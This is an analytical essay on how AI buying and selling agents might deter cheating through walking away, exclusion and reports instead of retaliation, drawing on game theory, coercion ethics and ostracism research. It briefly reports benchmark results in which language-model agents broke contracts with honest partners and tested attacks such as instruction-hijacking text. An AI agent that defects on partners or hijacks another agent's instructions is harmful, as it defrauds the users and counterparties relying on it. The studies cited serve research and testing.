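# Exclusion, disengagement and reputation as ways for AI agents to deter exploitation without retaliating

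## Between blocking an attack and striking back

Deterrence means discouraging someone from doing something by making them expect not to benefit from it. Most writing on the subject is about states and weapons, and focuses on two methods: defending so well that an attack would fail, and threatening to hurt the attacker afterwards. In ordinary life, people mostly use other methods, such as refusing to deal with someone who has cheated them, expelling the cheat from a group, or telling their friends. AI agents, meaning programs that negotiate, buy and sell on someone's behalf with little supervision, could do the same. Some have already traded real goods for their users in an experiment named Project Deal, which *BazaarBench* (2026) mentions as one of its forerunners.

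Suppose a catering firm's buying agent orders vegetables every week from a supplier's agent. One week the supplier's agent takes payment for forty crates, ships thirty, and reports the other ten as spoiled on the road. The buying agent later learns that nothing spoiled. It can add checks, such as counting each delivery before releasing payment. It can sabotage the supplier, perhaps by flooding its order system with false orders. It can also stop buying from the supplier, ask the marketplace where the two agents met to remove the supplier, or warn other buyers.

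AI agents readily cheat this way in tests. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes ContractSim, in which a customer agent and a supplier agent, both built on large language models, negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language. They then carry it out over alternating weeks of payment and production, while prices change, stock spoils and some deliveries go missing. The agents broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 percent of episodes, and they kept doing so when the contracts became easier to satisfy. Direct instructions or institutional incentives against defection cut the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, but the agents then earned significantly less. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where agents for diners deal with agents for restaurants, tests trickery before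 any contract exists, using fake credentials, psychological persuasion, and text that hijacks the other agent's instructions.

### Denial, punishment and what fits neither

The usual division of deterrence into denial and punishment comes from the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who set it out in a 1959 monograph and again in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Deterrence by denial persuades an enemy that its attack will fail or gain too little to be worthwhile. Deterrence by punishment leaves the attack possible but threatens a loss afterwards, which *Beyond deterrence* (2023) describes as far greater than anything the aggressor could hope to gain. Both act on the enemy's intentions, whereas defense, which Snyder treated separately, acts on its capability. One measure can both defend and deter, as when a good lock stops a burglar who tries it and discourages others who see it.

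In *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Yamashita uses Snyder's 1959 monograph to compare denial with punishment. A defender will very probably carry out a denial, but the damage to the attacker is modest and fairly easy to work out in advance. Nuclear punishment would do enormous damage, but the defender may hesitate to carry it out because the other side can strike back.

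In the vegetable trade, counting crates before paying is denial. *BazaarBench* models a more elaborate check, which compares what marketplace agents claim with records of who owns an item, what condition it is in and what its seller has already promised. Flooding the order system is retaliation, which means inflicting a loss on the aggressor (the party that cheats, exploits or threatens) beyond ceasing to benefit it. Crashing the system does not recover the ten crates. Schelling argues in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that hurting someone gains nothing in itself, so unless the motive is sport or revenge, it can only serve to change someone's behavior.

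| The buying agent's response | What it does to the supplier | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the crates before paying | Makes the next short delivery fail | Denial |
| Floods the order system | Damages something the supplier already has | Retaliation |
| Stops buying | Ends the supplier's income from this buyer | Disengagement |
| Has the marketplace remove the supplier | Ends its income from everyone who trades there | Exclusion |
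| Warns other buyers | Gives others grounds to refuse it | Report |

An agent disengages when it refuses further dealings with another party. A group excludes, or ostracizes, a party when it refuses to deal with that party or to let it share in the group's benefits. A report is a statement to third parties about what someone did, and a blacklist is a shared record of parties that its users refuse to deal with. None of these fits neatly into Snyder's categories. By the time the buyer walks away, the supplier has already made the short delivery and been paid. The supplier loses only the honest profit it would have made in later weeks, not anything it already had.

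Any deterrent effect of disengagement must come from the honest trade it ends. Leaving also works as denial, since a supplier cannot cheat a customer it no longer has, but this only prevents further cheating. It gives the supplier no reason to refrain the first time, and a supplier that only ever meant to cheat once has no reason to care if the customer then leaves.

The opposite objection is that exclusion is simply punishment. The economists Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, call it a form of retaliation. The label has some justification in their model, because an expelled player ends up worse off than a member of a group in which everybody cheats. How far a refusal to deal counts as harm depends on the baseline used to measure the loss, and people can reasonably disagree about that baseline. But breaking a supplier's equipment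 is a different mechanism from declining its next invoice, and the difference affects when each will work.

Snyder did not think that punishment and denial were the only kinds of deterrence, or that they could be cleanly separated. Yamashita quotes his admission that "an absolutely sharp distinction" between the two is impossible. Snyder also allowed that an aggressor might hold back for fear of losing moral standing with uncommitted countries, which is close to what an exploiter risks when it is reported. Later writers have added further categories. *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* places inflicting costs between punishment and denial and notes that the two overlap. Soesanto, in *Cyber Deterrence Revisited*, lists entanglement and reputation separately from both. In the literature on cyber conflict, entanglement means that attacker and victim depend on each other so heavily that a successful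 attack damages the attacker too, even if nobody responds. The supplier's position is similar, except that it suffers a loss only if the buyer decides to leave.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard tool for working out when the loss of future trade outweighs the gain from cheating. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Here, cooperating means delivering or paying as agreed, and defecting means short-changing the other side. The payoffs below are profits in arbitrary units, with the supplier's first in each pair.

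| | Buyer cooperates | Buyer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Supplier defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cheating a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the victim with 0. Honest trade earns each side 3, and mutual cheating earns each side 1. If the two will meet only once, cheating is better whatever the other does, because it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a cheater. Two players who reason this way therefore get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by trading honestly.

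Denial can change this even in a single meeting. Suppose the buyer cooperates unless its checks catch a short delivery, which they do with probability q, and a caught supplier earns 0. Cheating then earns 5(1 − q) on average, which is less than the 3 from honesty when q is above 0.4. Retaliation can also work in a single meeting if the supplier believes the threat. Cheating earns 2 more than honesty, so threatening a loss of L deters cheating when p × L exceeds 2, where p is the probability that the buyer carries out the threat. A loss of 30 is enough even if the buyer follows through only one time in ten.

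Under that sum, the defender must threaten a slightly larger loss than under the formula Yamashita takes from the political scientist Alexander George. In George's formula, deterrence is likely to succeed when p(C + R) > (1 − p)B, where p is the probability of a response, C and R are the cost and damage the aggressor would suffer, and B is its benefit. The formula counts the benefit only when no response comes. This fits an invasion that the defender repels, because the aggressor then gains nothing. But a supplier that has already been paid keeps its gain whether or not the buyer responds, so the threatened loss has to outweigh the whole gain.

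Disengagement can deter a supplier only if there may be later trades to withdraw and the supplier cares about them. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight the supplier puts on next round's payoff relative to this round's. With weekly rounds and δ = 0.9, a profit of 3 next week counts as 2.7 today, and the same profit in two weeks counts as 2.43. A supplier may discount later profits because it is impatient or because the later trades may never happen. If the relationship has a one-in-ten chance of ending each week for unrelated reasons, even a perfectly patient supplier should use δ = 0.9.

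Now let the buyer cooperate until the supplier cheats, and defect in every round after that. Game theorists call this rule grim trigger. A supplier that stays honest earns

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A supplier that cheats now gets 5 this week and then 1 a week for good, because its best reply to a buyer that always defects is to defect as well:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Honesty does at least as well as cheating when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. When δ is 0.9, honesty yields 30 and cheating yields 14. When δ is 0.3, honesty yields about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4, so the supplier cheats.

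The threshold comes with some conditions. Repetition makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it, since two players who both defect in every round also have no reason, taken singly, to change. A known final round is worse still. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nothing said about the last round can reward good behavior in the one before it, and, as Hirshleifer and Rasmusen recount, the reasoning runs back to the start until both players defect throughout. (Their own contribution is to show that the power to expel can stop this unraveling.)

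AI agents may not reason this way at all. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of language-model agents in social dilemmas, found that their cooperation in repeated games was insensitive to the probability of further rounds, and notes that earlier work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma had found the same. So δ ≥ 1/2 describes what a calculating supplier should do, but it is a poor predictor of what the models in that test would do.

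The plain game is also limited because a buyer can respond to cheating only by defecting in turn while continuing to trade, whereas a real buyer can leave. If the buyer leaves, the supplier's outside option replaces the 1 in the second sum. This is what the supplier earns per round once this buyer, or a whole group of buyers, stops dealing with it. A supplier with many other customers may lose very little when one buyer leaves. Exclusion and reports matter largely because they can make the outside option worse.

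### Why not retaliate, and why not do nothing

A large enough threat of retaliation can deter exploitation even between agents that will never deal with each other again, but it carries two risks. The first is escalation. The supplier can sabotage the buyer back, and even mild forms of answering in kind can lock two agents into a feud. If two agents each copy the other's previous move, a single delivery that the buyer misreads as a cheat sets them alternating between 5 and 0. They then average 2.5 a week instead of the 3 they had been earning, and nothing in either agent's rule ends the cycle. Such misreadings will happen because stock in ContractSim can spoil and deliveries can go missing, so an agent that retaliates for every shortfall will sometimes strike an innocent partner. Losing a customer also harms an innocent supplier, but the supplier keeps its equipment and has less reason to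 hit back. The second risk is that an agent might learn to value harm for its own sake. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton distinguish this from punishing for a purpose, and warn that training meant to teach purposeful punishment could produce spite instead.

An agent that never responds to cheating is worse off than it might seem from the sums above. If the buyer cooperates whatever happens, the supplier earns 5 every week by cheating and 3 by being honest, so honesty doesn't pay at any discount factor. Sajja and colleagues build this into their framework, where a rational complier keeps to the contract because it expects its partner to do the same, and a rational exploiter does the best it can for itself against such a complier. Macé and colleagues acknowledge, as a related drawback of their own position, that an AI system seen as less spiteful may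 get worse offers from its competitors, though they expect the effect to be fairly small.

Sajja and colleagues also define a conditional complier, which honors the contract until it observes a breach and then switches to whatever serves it best against an exploiter. For the catering firm's agent, that might well mean taking its orders elsewhere. The rule protects the agent without making it want the exploiter to suffer, so it is a natural starting point for an agent that should neither be exploited nor seek revenge. It leaves open when the prospect of losing a partner, group membership or a good reputation deters a party that would otherwise cheat, and whether an agent can rely on that prospect without being punitive in what it does or wants.

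## When refusing to deal counts as harm

Disengagement, exclusion and reports all disadvantage the aggressor, but people who defend these responses can still claim that they do no harm, since a supplier that loses a customer is no poorer than one that never had that customer. Whether this is right depends on the baseline against which harm is measured. Philosophers have argued about baselines since 1969, mainly to explain how a threat differs from an offer.

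### Threats, offers and three baselines

Robert Nozick's paper "Coercion" started the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his account, in which one party coerces another when it sets out to stop the other from doing something, credibly announces a consequence that would make doing it the worse choice, and succeeds partly for that reason. Suppose the catering firm's buying agent announces that it will stop ordering if the supplier ever cheats, and the supplier ships all forty crates partly because of this. The buyer meets every condition, yet few people would call this coercion. An ordinary sale has the same form, since a shop hands over the goods if and only if the customer pays.

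The usual way to separate the two is to take the outcome that the recipient likes less and compare it with a baseline. A robber's victim who keeps her purse gets hurt, which would not normally happen, so the robber has made a threat. A customer who turns down a vacation package simply goes without one, as she would have anyway, so the salesman has made an offer. For the supplier, the less welcome outcome is losing the buyer's orders, and there are at least three positions to compare it with:

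- what the supplier would have had if the two had never met;
- what it could normally expect;
- what it was entitled to.

Suppose honest trade with this buyer earns the supplier 3 a week, and without the buyer it could fill the same hours with other work worth 1. If the buyer leaves, the supplier loses nothing compared with never having met the buyer, but it loses 2 a week compared with what it expected. Whether it loses anything it was entitled to depends on the contract. If orders run from week to week, it has no claim to the next one. If the contract promises four weeks' notice whatever happens, a buyer that leaves at once deprives it of 2 a week for four weeks, or 8 in total. Sabotaging the supplier's order system, by contrast, can leave it worse off than all three baselines.

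So a refusal can impose a loss without doing harm, provided that loss and harm are measured from different baselines. The supplier is deterred by the prospect of losing the 2 a week it gets from honest trade, while someone defending the refusal measures harm from the supplier's position before the two met. This is consistent, but the defender needs a reason to prefer one baseline to another.

Expectation alone is a poor guide to whether refusing to deal is harmful. *Coercion* (2026), a university ethics handout, gives Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt preferred a "subtraction baseline", which is close to asking what the customers would have had without the merchant. Expectation misleads in the opposite direction in Nozick's own example, where a slave owner who beats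 a slave every day offers to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. Because the slave expects the beating, the proposal looks like an offer, but it is plainly a threat. Similarly, if a marketplace expelled sellers at random every month, expulsion would be predictable but still harmful.

When the expected and the moral course of events differ, Nozick used whichever one the recipient prefers as the baseline. This works for the slave but gives an odd result for the supplier. A supplier that has cheated unnoticed for a year has no right to further orders, but it expects them and would prefer the baseline on which they continue. The buyer's warning that it will leave would then count as a threat.

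Alan Wertheimer avoids this by basing his account of coercion on what people are entitled to. He argues that a proposal coerces only if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which usually means violating a right, and the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in. A buyer that stops ordering from a cheating supplier normally violates no right, however much the supplier suffers. Critics object that this makes the definition of coercion depend on a prior moral judgment. Kiener's *Coercion*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to coerce someone legitimately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer also accepted that several baselines are useful and that the right one depends on what is at issue.

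There is a strong case that a refusal to deal is harmless if it leaves the target no worse off than if the two parties had never met and also respects the target's entitlements. If only one of these conditions holds, calling the refusal harmless requires more argument.

### Where the baselines come apart

| What the refuser does | Loss compared with never having met | Loss compared with normal expectations | Loss compared with entitlement |
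|---|---|---|---|
| Stops buying from a cheat | None | Yes | None, unless a contract promises more orders |
| Expels a cheat from the only marketplace | Yes, if the marketplace displaced other outlets | Yes | Disputed |
| Refuses anyone who deals with the cheat | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Truthfully reports the cheat, whose business then fails | Yes | Yes | None, if customers are free to leave |
| Threatens to leave an honest supplier to get a lower price | None, unless the supplier invested in the relationship | Yes | None, unless a contract fixes the price |

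Losing one marketplace among many is much like losing one customer, but an agent that loses the only marketplace may be in the position of John Stuart Mill's workers, who he thought might as well be in prison as "excluded from the means of earning their bread". Joan McGregor, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia, would judge such cases by bargaining power instead of baselines. In her view, a stronger party can coerce a weaker one if the weaker depends on it, for instance because it has no other partners, and if the stronger can influence whether the weaker suffers a serious evil such as the loss of its health or security. The stronger party coerces when it takes advantage of that position. The outcast in Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model similarly has few alternatives.

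The comparison with never having met is also ambiguous here. Suppose the supplier used to have a stall in a street market, which closed after everyone moved to an online marketplace. If the supplier alone had never joined, it would have no customers now, so expulsion seems to leave it no worse off. But if the online marketplace had never existed, the supplier would still have its stall.

David Zimmerman's example of an island employer supports the second comparison. The employer offers a destitute person work for a pittance, but also stops anyone from building a boat to leave. Zimmerman compares the offer with what the person could have had without that interference, and concludes that the offer is coercive. A critic could reply that the coercion lies in blocking the boats rather than in the offer. Either way, a marketplace that has blocked its sellers' other outlets, perhaps through exclusive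 contracts, bears some responsibility for their dependence on it.

A buyer interferes in a similar way when it refuses to deal with anyone who still deals with the supplier. The supplier loses customers it would have had if it had never met this buyer, and those customers face a penalty although they cheated nobody. The buyer may describe this as the ordinary freedom to choose its partners, but it has a better case if it is protecting itself, for example by avoiding a wholesaler who might pass on the cheating supplier's spoiled vegetables.

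Exclusion can also spread without pressure. In *Infants and Toddlers Expect Others Will Shun the Previously Excluded*, Kristensen, Fonn and colleagues showed 96 infants aged 10 to 18 months a cartoon in which a group welcomed one character and moved away from another. The infants looked for an average of 18.5 seconds when a neutral onlooker then approached the shunned character, and 15.9 seconds when it approached the welcomed one. Infants tend to look longer at what surprises them, so they probably expected the onlooker to prefer the welcomed character. The first buyer interferes with the supplier's other customers if they leave because it would otherwise cut them off too, but not if they leave on their own judgment.

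A true report can do more damage than either kind of refusal. Suppose the buyer tells other customers about the ten missing crates, and so many leave that the supplier closes. The supplier is much worse off than if it had never met the buyer. Entitlement is the better baseline here, because the supplier had no right to orders that depended on its customers' ignorance. But entitlement does not settle how large a loss is fair. Closing a firm over ten crates seems excessive, even if no customer intended it.

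Attaching a demand to a report can also make it coercive. Kiener describes someone who threatens to report a person's crimes unless that person enrolls in a clinical trial. Reporting the crimes is legitimate, but on some accounts of coercion the unrelated demand turns it into undue pressure. By the same reasoning, the buyer may well be justified in threatening to warn others unless the supplier refunds the ten crates, but demanding a hundred free crates instead would be blackmail.

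A threat to leave can itself be used to exploit. A buyer that tells an honest supplier it will go elsewhere unless the price drops by a tenth is usually just bargaining. But suppose the supplier has bought a refrigerated van that is useful only for this customer. Losing the customer would leave the supplier worse off than if they had never met, so the buyer can push the price down until the supplier barely covers its running costs. In Zimmerman's view, a buyer that merely uses its stronger position exploits the supplier, while one that blocked the supplier's alternatives coerces it.

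The buyer's demand therefore matters as much as its threat. Kiener contrasts an employer who threatens to fire a worker for neglecting her duties with one who threatens to fire her for refusing sex. The penalty is the same, but only the demand that she do her job is legitimate. In Stephen White's explanation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia summarizes it, a conditional threat makes the recipient responsible for whether the threatener carries it out, and this burden is often unfair. It seems fair to put it on a supplier that is tempted to cheat, since that supplier can avoid the loss by being honest. An honest supplier facing a demand for a discount can avoid the loss only by giving up money it has a right to keep.

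### What exclusion does to people

Exclusion is painful for people, apart from any money or contracts they lose. The psychologist Kipling Williams began studying this after two strangers in a park threw him a Frisbee, played with him for a few minutes and then stopped throwing it to him. He turned the episode into Cyberball, a computer game in which a participant plays catch with two characters who seem to be other people but are run by a program. *Social exclusion increases interpersonal distance through need threat* uses a version with 30 throws, in which an included player receives ten and an excluded player receives two at the start and then none.

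Williams's *The Pain of Exclusion*, in Scientific American, describes an early study in which 1,486 people from 62 countries played an online game. Players who were excluded for a few minutes reported less sense of belonging, self-esteem, control and meaning in their lives, and felt sad and angry. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) later pooled 120 Cyberball studies with 11,869 participants. On the first measure after the game, excluded players scored on average 1.36 standard deviations worse than included ones. If scores follow a bell curve, the average excluded player did worse than about 91 percent of included players. The gap was 0.73 standard deviations on the last measure, taken on average about five minutes after the game. Results varied widely between studies, and a few found little effect or the reverse.

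Exclusion hurts even when it brings a material benefit. Williams and a colleague told some players that they would lose money whenever they received the ball. Those players still felt bad about being left out. Being excluded by the Ku Klux Klan hurt people who despised the group as much as being excluded by like-minded people did.

These studies mostly compare exclusion with inclusion, so they do not directly show whether a person would have been better off never playing. In *Here Comes Revenge*, participants rated the satisfaction of their psychological needs at 3.88 after inclusion, 1.93 after exclusion, and 3.94 once the researchers had explained the experiment. If the last figure is close to their normal level, exclusion left them worse off than if they had never played, although they had lost nothing they owned and had no right to the ball. Recovery can take longer, as in *When a Negative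 Experience Sticks With You*, where excluded participants reported a more negative impact several hours after leaving the laboratory, despite a debriefing.

What excluded people do next also matters for deterrence. Some try to fit in. In one experiment Williams describes, excluded players were more likely than included ones to copy a majority's wrong answers. Others become aggressive. Williams and a student told some undergraduates that nobody in their group wanted to work with them, and others that everybody did. Each then prepared food for a newcomer who disliked spice and had played no part in the rejection. The rejected students added 14.35 grams of hot sauce on average, and the others added 1.75 grams. An agent that excludes a person may therefore provoke some of the retaliation it was trying to avoid, possibly against a bystander.

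Exclusion by a machine can also hurt people. *How low can you go* reports a comparable effect in participants who believed they were playing against a computer. The experiments measure changes in people's feelings, bodies and behavior, and they give no reason to think that exclusion hurts an AI system, such as a supplier's agent that loses an order. In a study at Imperial College London, which Brogan describes in *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study*, 244 people watched another player treat an AI player fairly or leave it out of Cyberball. Most tried to make up for the unfair treatment by throwing the AI player the ball more often, which is evidence of human sympathy rather than of distress in the AI. When a marketplace expels an agent, the suffering to worry about is that of the people who depend on its trade, such as a supplier's owners and staff.

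### Exclusion as social punishment

The philosopher Linda Radzik regards many refusals to deal as punishment, and defends some of them. In the lectures that open *The Ethics of Social Punishment* (2020), by Radzik, Bennett and colleagues, she defines punishment as authorized, intentional, reprobative, reactive harming. That is, someone with the standing to punish deliberately harms a person in response to a perceived wrong, to express disapproval. She focuses mainly on informal punishments, which people impose outside any official role, such as rebukes, pointed avoidance and consumer boycotts. A marketplace operator that removes a seller is closer to what she calls formal punishment, which she treats separately.

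*Everyday Punishment*, Messina's review of Radzik's book, explains when Radzik thinks informal punishment is justified. The target must have done wrong, and the punishment must aim to pressure the target into making amends and improving morally. Deterring others or vindicating the victim is not enough. By this standard, a permanent blacklist is hard to defend, because a supplier that can never get off the list has little reason to repay anyone. Warning other buyers behind the supplier's back also falls short because, as Radzik argues about gossip, it never confronts the wrongdoer with the wrong. Radzik adds that the targets of social punishment rarely get a fair hearing and that public punishment easily grows out of proportion.

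Messina finds this too generous to wrongdoers, because some are too stubborn to improve and refusing to punish them protects them at their victims' expense. The objection has some force in trade between AI agents, where the supplier's software may have no moral character to improve but its customers still need protection. However, customers can be protected without punishing anyone.

Others apply the word "punishment" more widely than Radzik does. Zaibert (2022), in *Punishment With and Without the State*, recalls a dinner at which a guest spent the evening humiliating his companion. Zaibert was deliberately cold to the guest, though probably too subtly for anyone to notice the intention. He considers this punishment because he wanted the guest to suffer for what he was doing, and he doesn't think punishment has to come from an authority. Kristensen and colleagues also describe exclusion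 as punishment, but for an evolutionary reason. The excluders lose less by it than the outcast does, which makes it practical for groups to use against cheats.

Radzik and Zaibert both define punishment partly by intention, so exclusion is only sometimes punishment. In Radzik's example, a sheriff who seals a cave and accidentally traps a criminal inside has not punished him. Trapping the criminal knowingly would not be punishment either, if the sheriff did it to stop the man from testifying against him. Likewise, a buyer that leaves because it expects more short deliveries is not punishing the supplier, even if it knows the supplier will lose money. A buyer that would rather keep buying, but leaves so that the supplier's loss will frighten others, does intend the loss. If it also means to express disapproval, its refusal amounts to punishment.

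### A test for refusals

Judging a refusal therefore requires looking at both its effect on the target and the refuser's reasons. Three questions cover most of what matters:

1. What does the refusal leave the target with?
2. Would the refuser still refuse if this deterred nobody?
3. Does the refuser treat a larger loss to the target as a gain?

A refusal to deal does no material harm if the target keeps everything it is entitled to and everything it would have had without the refuser. A group that controls something essential can do material harm by refusing, even when its motives are good. The group could reduce the harm by leaving the target another way to earn a living, or by readmitting the target once it has made amends.

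A refusal to deal is self-protection if the refuser would refuse even if doing so deterred no one. The catering firm is protecting itself if it would leave simply because other suppliers are more reliable. But if this supplier is still the best available despite occasional cheating, and the firm leaves only to deter others, it is making an example of the supplier. The refusal might still be justified, but the firm's freedom to choose suppliers is no longer a sufficient defense. The firm needs good evidence of the cheating and a reason to think that the supplier's loss is proportionate to it.

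The question about larger losses draws on Grant Lamond, who argues that coercive threats are distinctively wrong because they propose doing something because the other person does not want it. The Stanford Encyclopedia offers the counterexample of someone who arranges for a social rival to sit between two bores at dinner, which is meant to disadvantage the rival but hardly needs a special justification. That may be true of a dinner party, where the only harm is a dull evening. But a trader that gains from every further loss to the supplier has a reason to keep causing them, for instance by driving away the supplier's new customers. One way to check for retaliation is to ask what the catering firm would do if the supplier found another buyer. If it would pay to ruin the deal, it is retaliating, because a firm that is only protecting itself has no reason to interfere, though it might warn the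 new buyer to count the crates.

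## Leaving a partner who cheats

Whether a cheating supplier finds another buyer also matters for deterrence, because it helps determine the supplier's outside option, written w from here on.

### How much the supplier has to lose

In the weekly trade described earlier, honesty earns the supplier 3 and cheating an honest buyer earns it 5. Suppose the buyer leaves for good as soon as the supplier cheats. An honest supplier still earns 3 / (1 − δ) in total. A supplier that cheats gets 5 this week and w in every later week:

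5 + wδ + wδ² + … = 5 + wδ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that honesty does at least as well when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + wδ. For any w below 5, this is the same as

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − w).

The last column of the table converts δ into the trade's average length, 1 / (1 − δ) weeks. This assumes a perfectly patient supplier, for which δ is just the chance that the trade survives another week.

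| What the supplier earns per week afterwards (w) | Lowest δ at which honesty pays | Average length of trade needed |
|---|---|---|
| −3, because the buyer sabotages it | 0.25 | 1.3 weeks |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 weeks |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 5 weeks |
| 3 or more | None | No length is enough |

If the supplier earns w = 1 a week after the buyer leaves, leaving deters cheating exactly as well as grim trigger, because the supplier would also earn 1 a week if the buyer stayed and cheated back. When w is 2.5, the supplier gains 2 by cheating and then loses only 0.5 a week, so the loss outweighs the gain only if the supplier cares about a good many future weeks. When w is 3, the supplier loses nothing when the buyer leaves, so the threat of leaving doesn't deter it.

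The top row shows what a buyer gives up by not retaliating. Suppose the supplier would earn 1 a week after losing the buyer, but the buyer could cut this to −3 through sabotage. The threat of sabotage then deters any supplier with a δ of at least 0.25, while the threat of leaving deters only those at 0.5 or above. The suppliers in between, which expect the trade to end soon or badly need money now, will cheat a buyer that merely leaves.

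The gap is wider when the supplier has good alternatives or the buyer could do more damage. It narrows if the supplier doubts that the buyer would go through with the sabotage. If the supplier thinks the buyer is equally likely to sabotage it or just leave, it expects −1 a week on average, and the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.33. When δ is 0.9, sabotage adds no deterrence unless the supplier's outside option is above about 2.8, because below that the prospect of losing the customer is already enough to deter cheating.

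### When the buyer will really leave

A buyer usually wants to carry out a threat to leave, which gives it a large advantage over a threat to retaliate. Once the buyer expects the supplier to keep cheating, staying is worth 0 a week if the buyer keeps cooperating and 1 if it cheats back, so any replacement worth more than 1 a week is better. Sabotage takes effort and invites a response, so a buyer that has already lost its ten crates may well decide against it.

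Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, analyze a game with the same payoffs in which either player can end the partnership, after which both live alone on the same fixed income. If that income is below 1, the threat to leave isn't credible, because even mutual cheating gives each player more than living alone. If it is above 3, both players prefer to live alone. For players with a 0.9 chance of surviving to the next round, the threat to leave protects cooperation when the income is between 1 and about 2.8.

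In that model, both players have the same alternatives, so good ones make the threat of leaving more credible but also less frightening. Real partners often have unequal alternatives. A buyer with twenty possible suppliers can easily leave a supplier with two customers, and doing so would greatly reduce the supplier's income. If the numbers are reversed, the supplier can cheat with little risk.

The cheat may also still be the best partner available to the buyer. Suppose every other supplier is farther away and worth only 2 a week to the catering firm. A supplier that cheats in a fraction c of weeks gives the firm 3(1 − c) a week on average, which is more than 2 if c is below a third. The supplier can therefore ship short one week in four, earn 3.5 a week instead of 3, and keep its customer.

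Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues, in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulate players that make this kind of judgment. Each player keeps an estimate of what every other player is worth to it, updates the estimate after each meeting, and refuses anyone whose estimate falls below a minimum. If the latest result has a weight of 0.3, for example, one cheat lowers an estimate of 3 to 2.1, and a second in a row lowers it to 1.47. A player with a minimum of 1.6 would stay after the first and leave after the second. The rule isolated persistent cheats, but the researchers' earlier work with it found that predatory players could form long relationships with victims by cheating only as often as the victims would tolerate. When players were intolerant of defection, some populations ended up with every player isolated.

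Switching costs can trap a buyer too. If the catering firm must spend 10 to connect its ordering software to a new supplier, and its own δ is 0.9, the expense equals a loss of 1 every week. A new supplier worth 3 then counts as only 2, which again leaves the current one free to cheat in almost a third of weeks. Money the firm has already spent on the current supplier and cannot recover should not affect whether it leaves, because that money is gone either way. People often let such sunk costs influence them anyway, and a supplier that knows this can exploit it.

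*Social cohesion V.S. task cohesion* (Qu, Kurokawa and Han, 2021) suggests that staying for reasons unrelated to a partner's behavior can sharply reduce cooperation. In its model, groups of five players decide whether to pay into a pot, which is tripled and shared equally, and players can leave if too many others pay nothing. Cooperation fell when players had an attachment to their group that did not depend on its record, and only about 10 percent of players cooperated when that attachment was strongest. Another kind of loyalty, leaving only after two unsatisfactory rounds in a row, raised cooperation because a single mistake no longer broke up a good group. The catering firm might likewise do well to overlook one short delivery, which could be due to real spoilage, and leave after a second.

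The supplier can also weaken the threat by promising to reform. If the firm believes the promise, keeping the supplier is worth 3 a week again, and leaving is no longer attractive. A supplier that foresees this has less reason to be honest from the start. The firm could commit to leaving regardless, but it would then be giving up income to punish the supplier, and the threat would lose much of its advantage over retaliation.

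### When everyone can leave

So far w has been fixed, but in a real market it depends on how soon a cheat can meet someone new and whether that person is honest. If the supplier earns 5 from a fresh victim in a fraction f of later weeks and 1 in the rest, its outside option is 5f + (1 − f), or 1 + 4f. This reaches 3 when f is one half, so the threat of losing the old victim doesn't deter a supplier that can find a new one every other week.

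Researchers study leaving a cheating partner by simulating populations in which strategies that earn more become more common. Many of these models include a simple rule: cooperate, stay with a partner who cooperates, and leave one who defects. Vanberg and Congleton described an early version in *Rationality, Morality, and Exit* (1992), in which a player never cheats and responds to cheating by leaving. Under Aktipis's "walk away" rule (2004), a player leaves a cheat and plays with whomever it meets next, so it needs no memory of past partners. In *Leave and let leave* (2014), Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo list "walk away" among several names for essentially the same strategy or close variants of it, and call the general mechanism conditional dissociation.

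The simplest case is Khodarinova and Webb's model, in which players who part stay alone, so a cheat gets only one victim. Cheats can still survive. With a survival chance of 0.75, the threat to leave works only if the payoff from living alone is less than about 2.33. When that payoff is 2.5, the population settles at 87.5 percent conditional cooperators and 12.5 percent defectors. The defectors do not take over because they never leave anyone, so two defectors who meet are stuck getting 1 each, and this happens more often as their numbers grow.

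In a simulation by Izquierdo and colleagues, players who leave a partner can find a new one. Each of the 400 players always cooperates or always defects, and has a fixed rule for when to stay and when to leave. Players without a partner enter a common pool, where they are paired at random and don't know what their new partner has done before. The payoffs are the same as in the vegetable trade, except that cheating an honest partner yields 4 instead of 5. When players lived for 5 rounds on average, cooperation almost disappeared. When they lived for 50, a high level of cooperation emerged and lasted, whichever strategy the population started with. For average lives between about 9 and 38 rounds, the population could settle into either high cooperation or almost none.

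Cheats never disappeared from the cooperative populations. For an average life of 20 rounds, and ignoring random changes of strategy, the model's formulas imply that 86 percent of pairs cooperate. But only about 61 percent of the players looking for a partner are cooperators, because cooperators who find each other stay together while cheats keep returning to the pool. A cheat therefore earns 4 in about six meetings out of ten and 1 in the others, an average of 2.8 per round. Cooperators average the same, since they earn 3 with each other and nothing with a cheat. If more players cheated, the pool would contain fewer cooperators and cheats would earn less.

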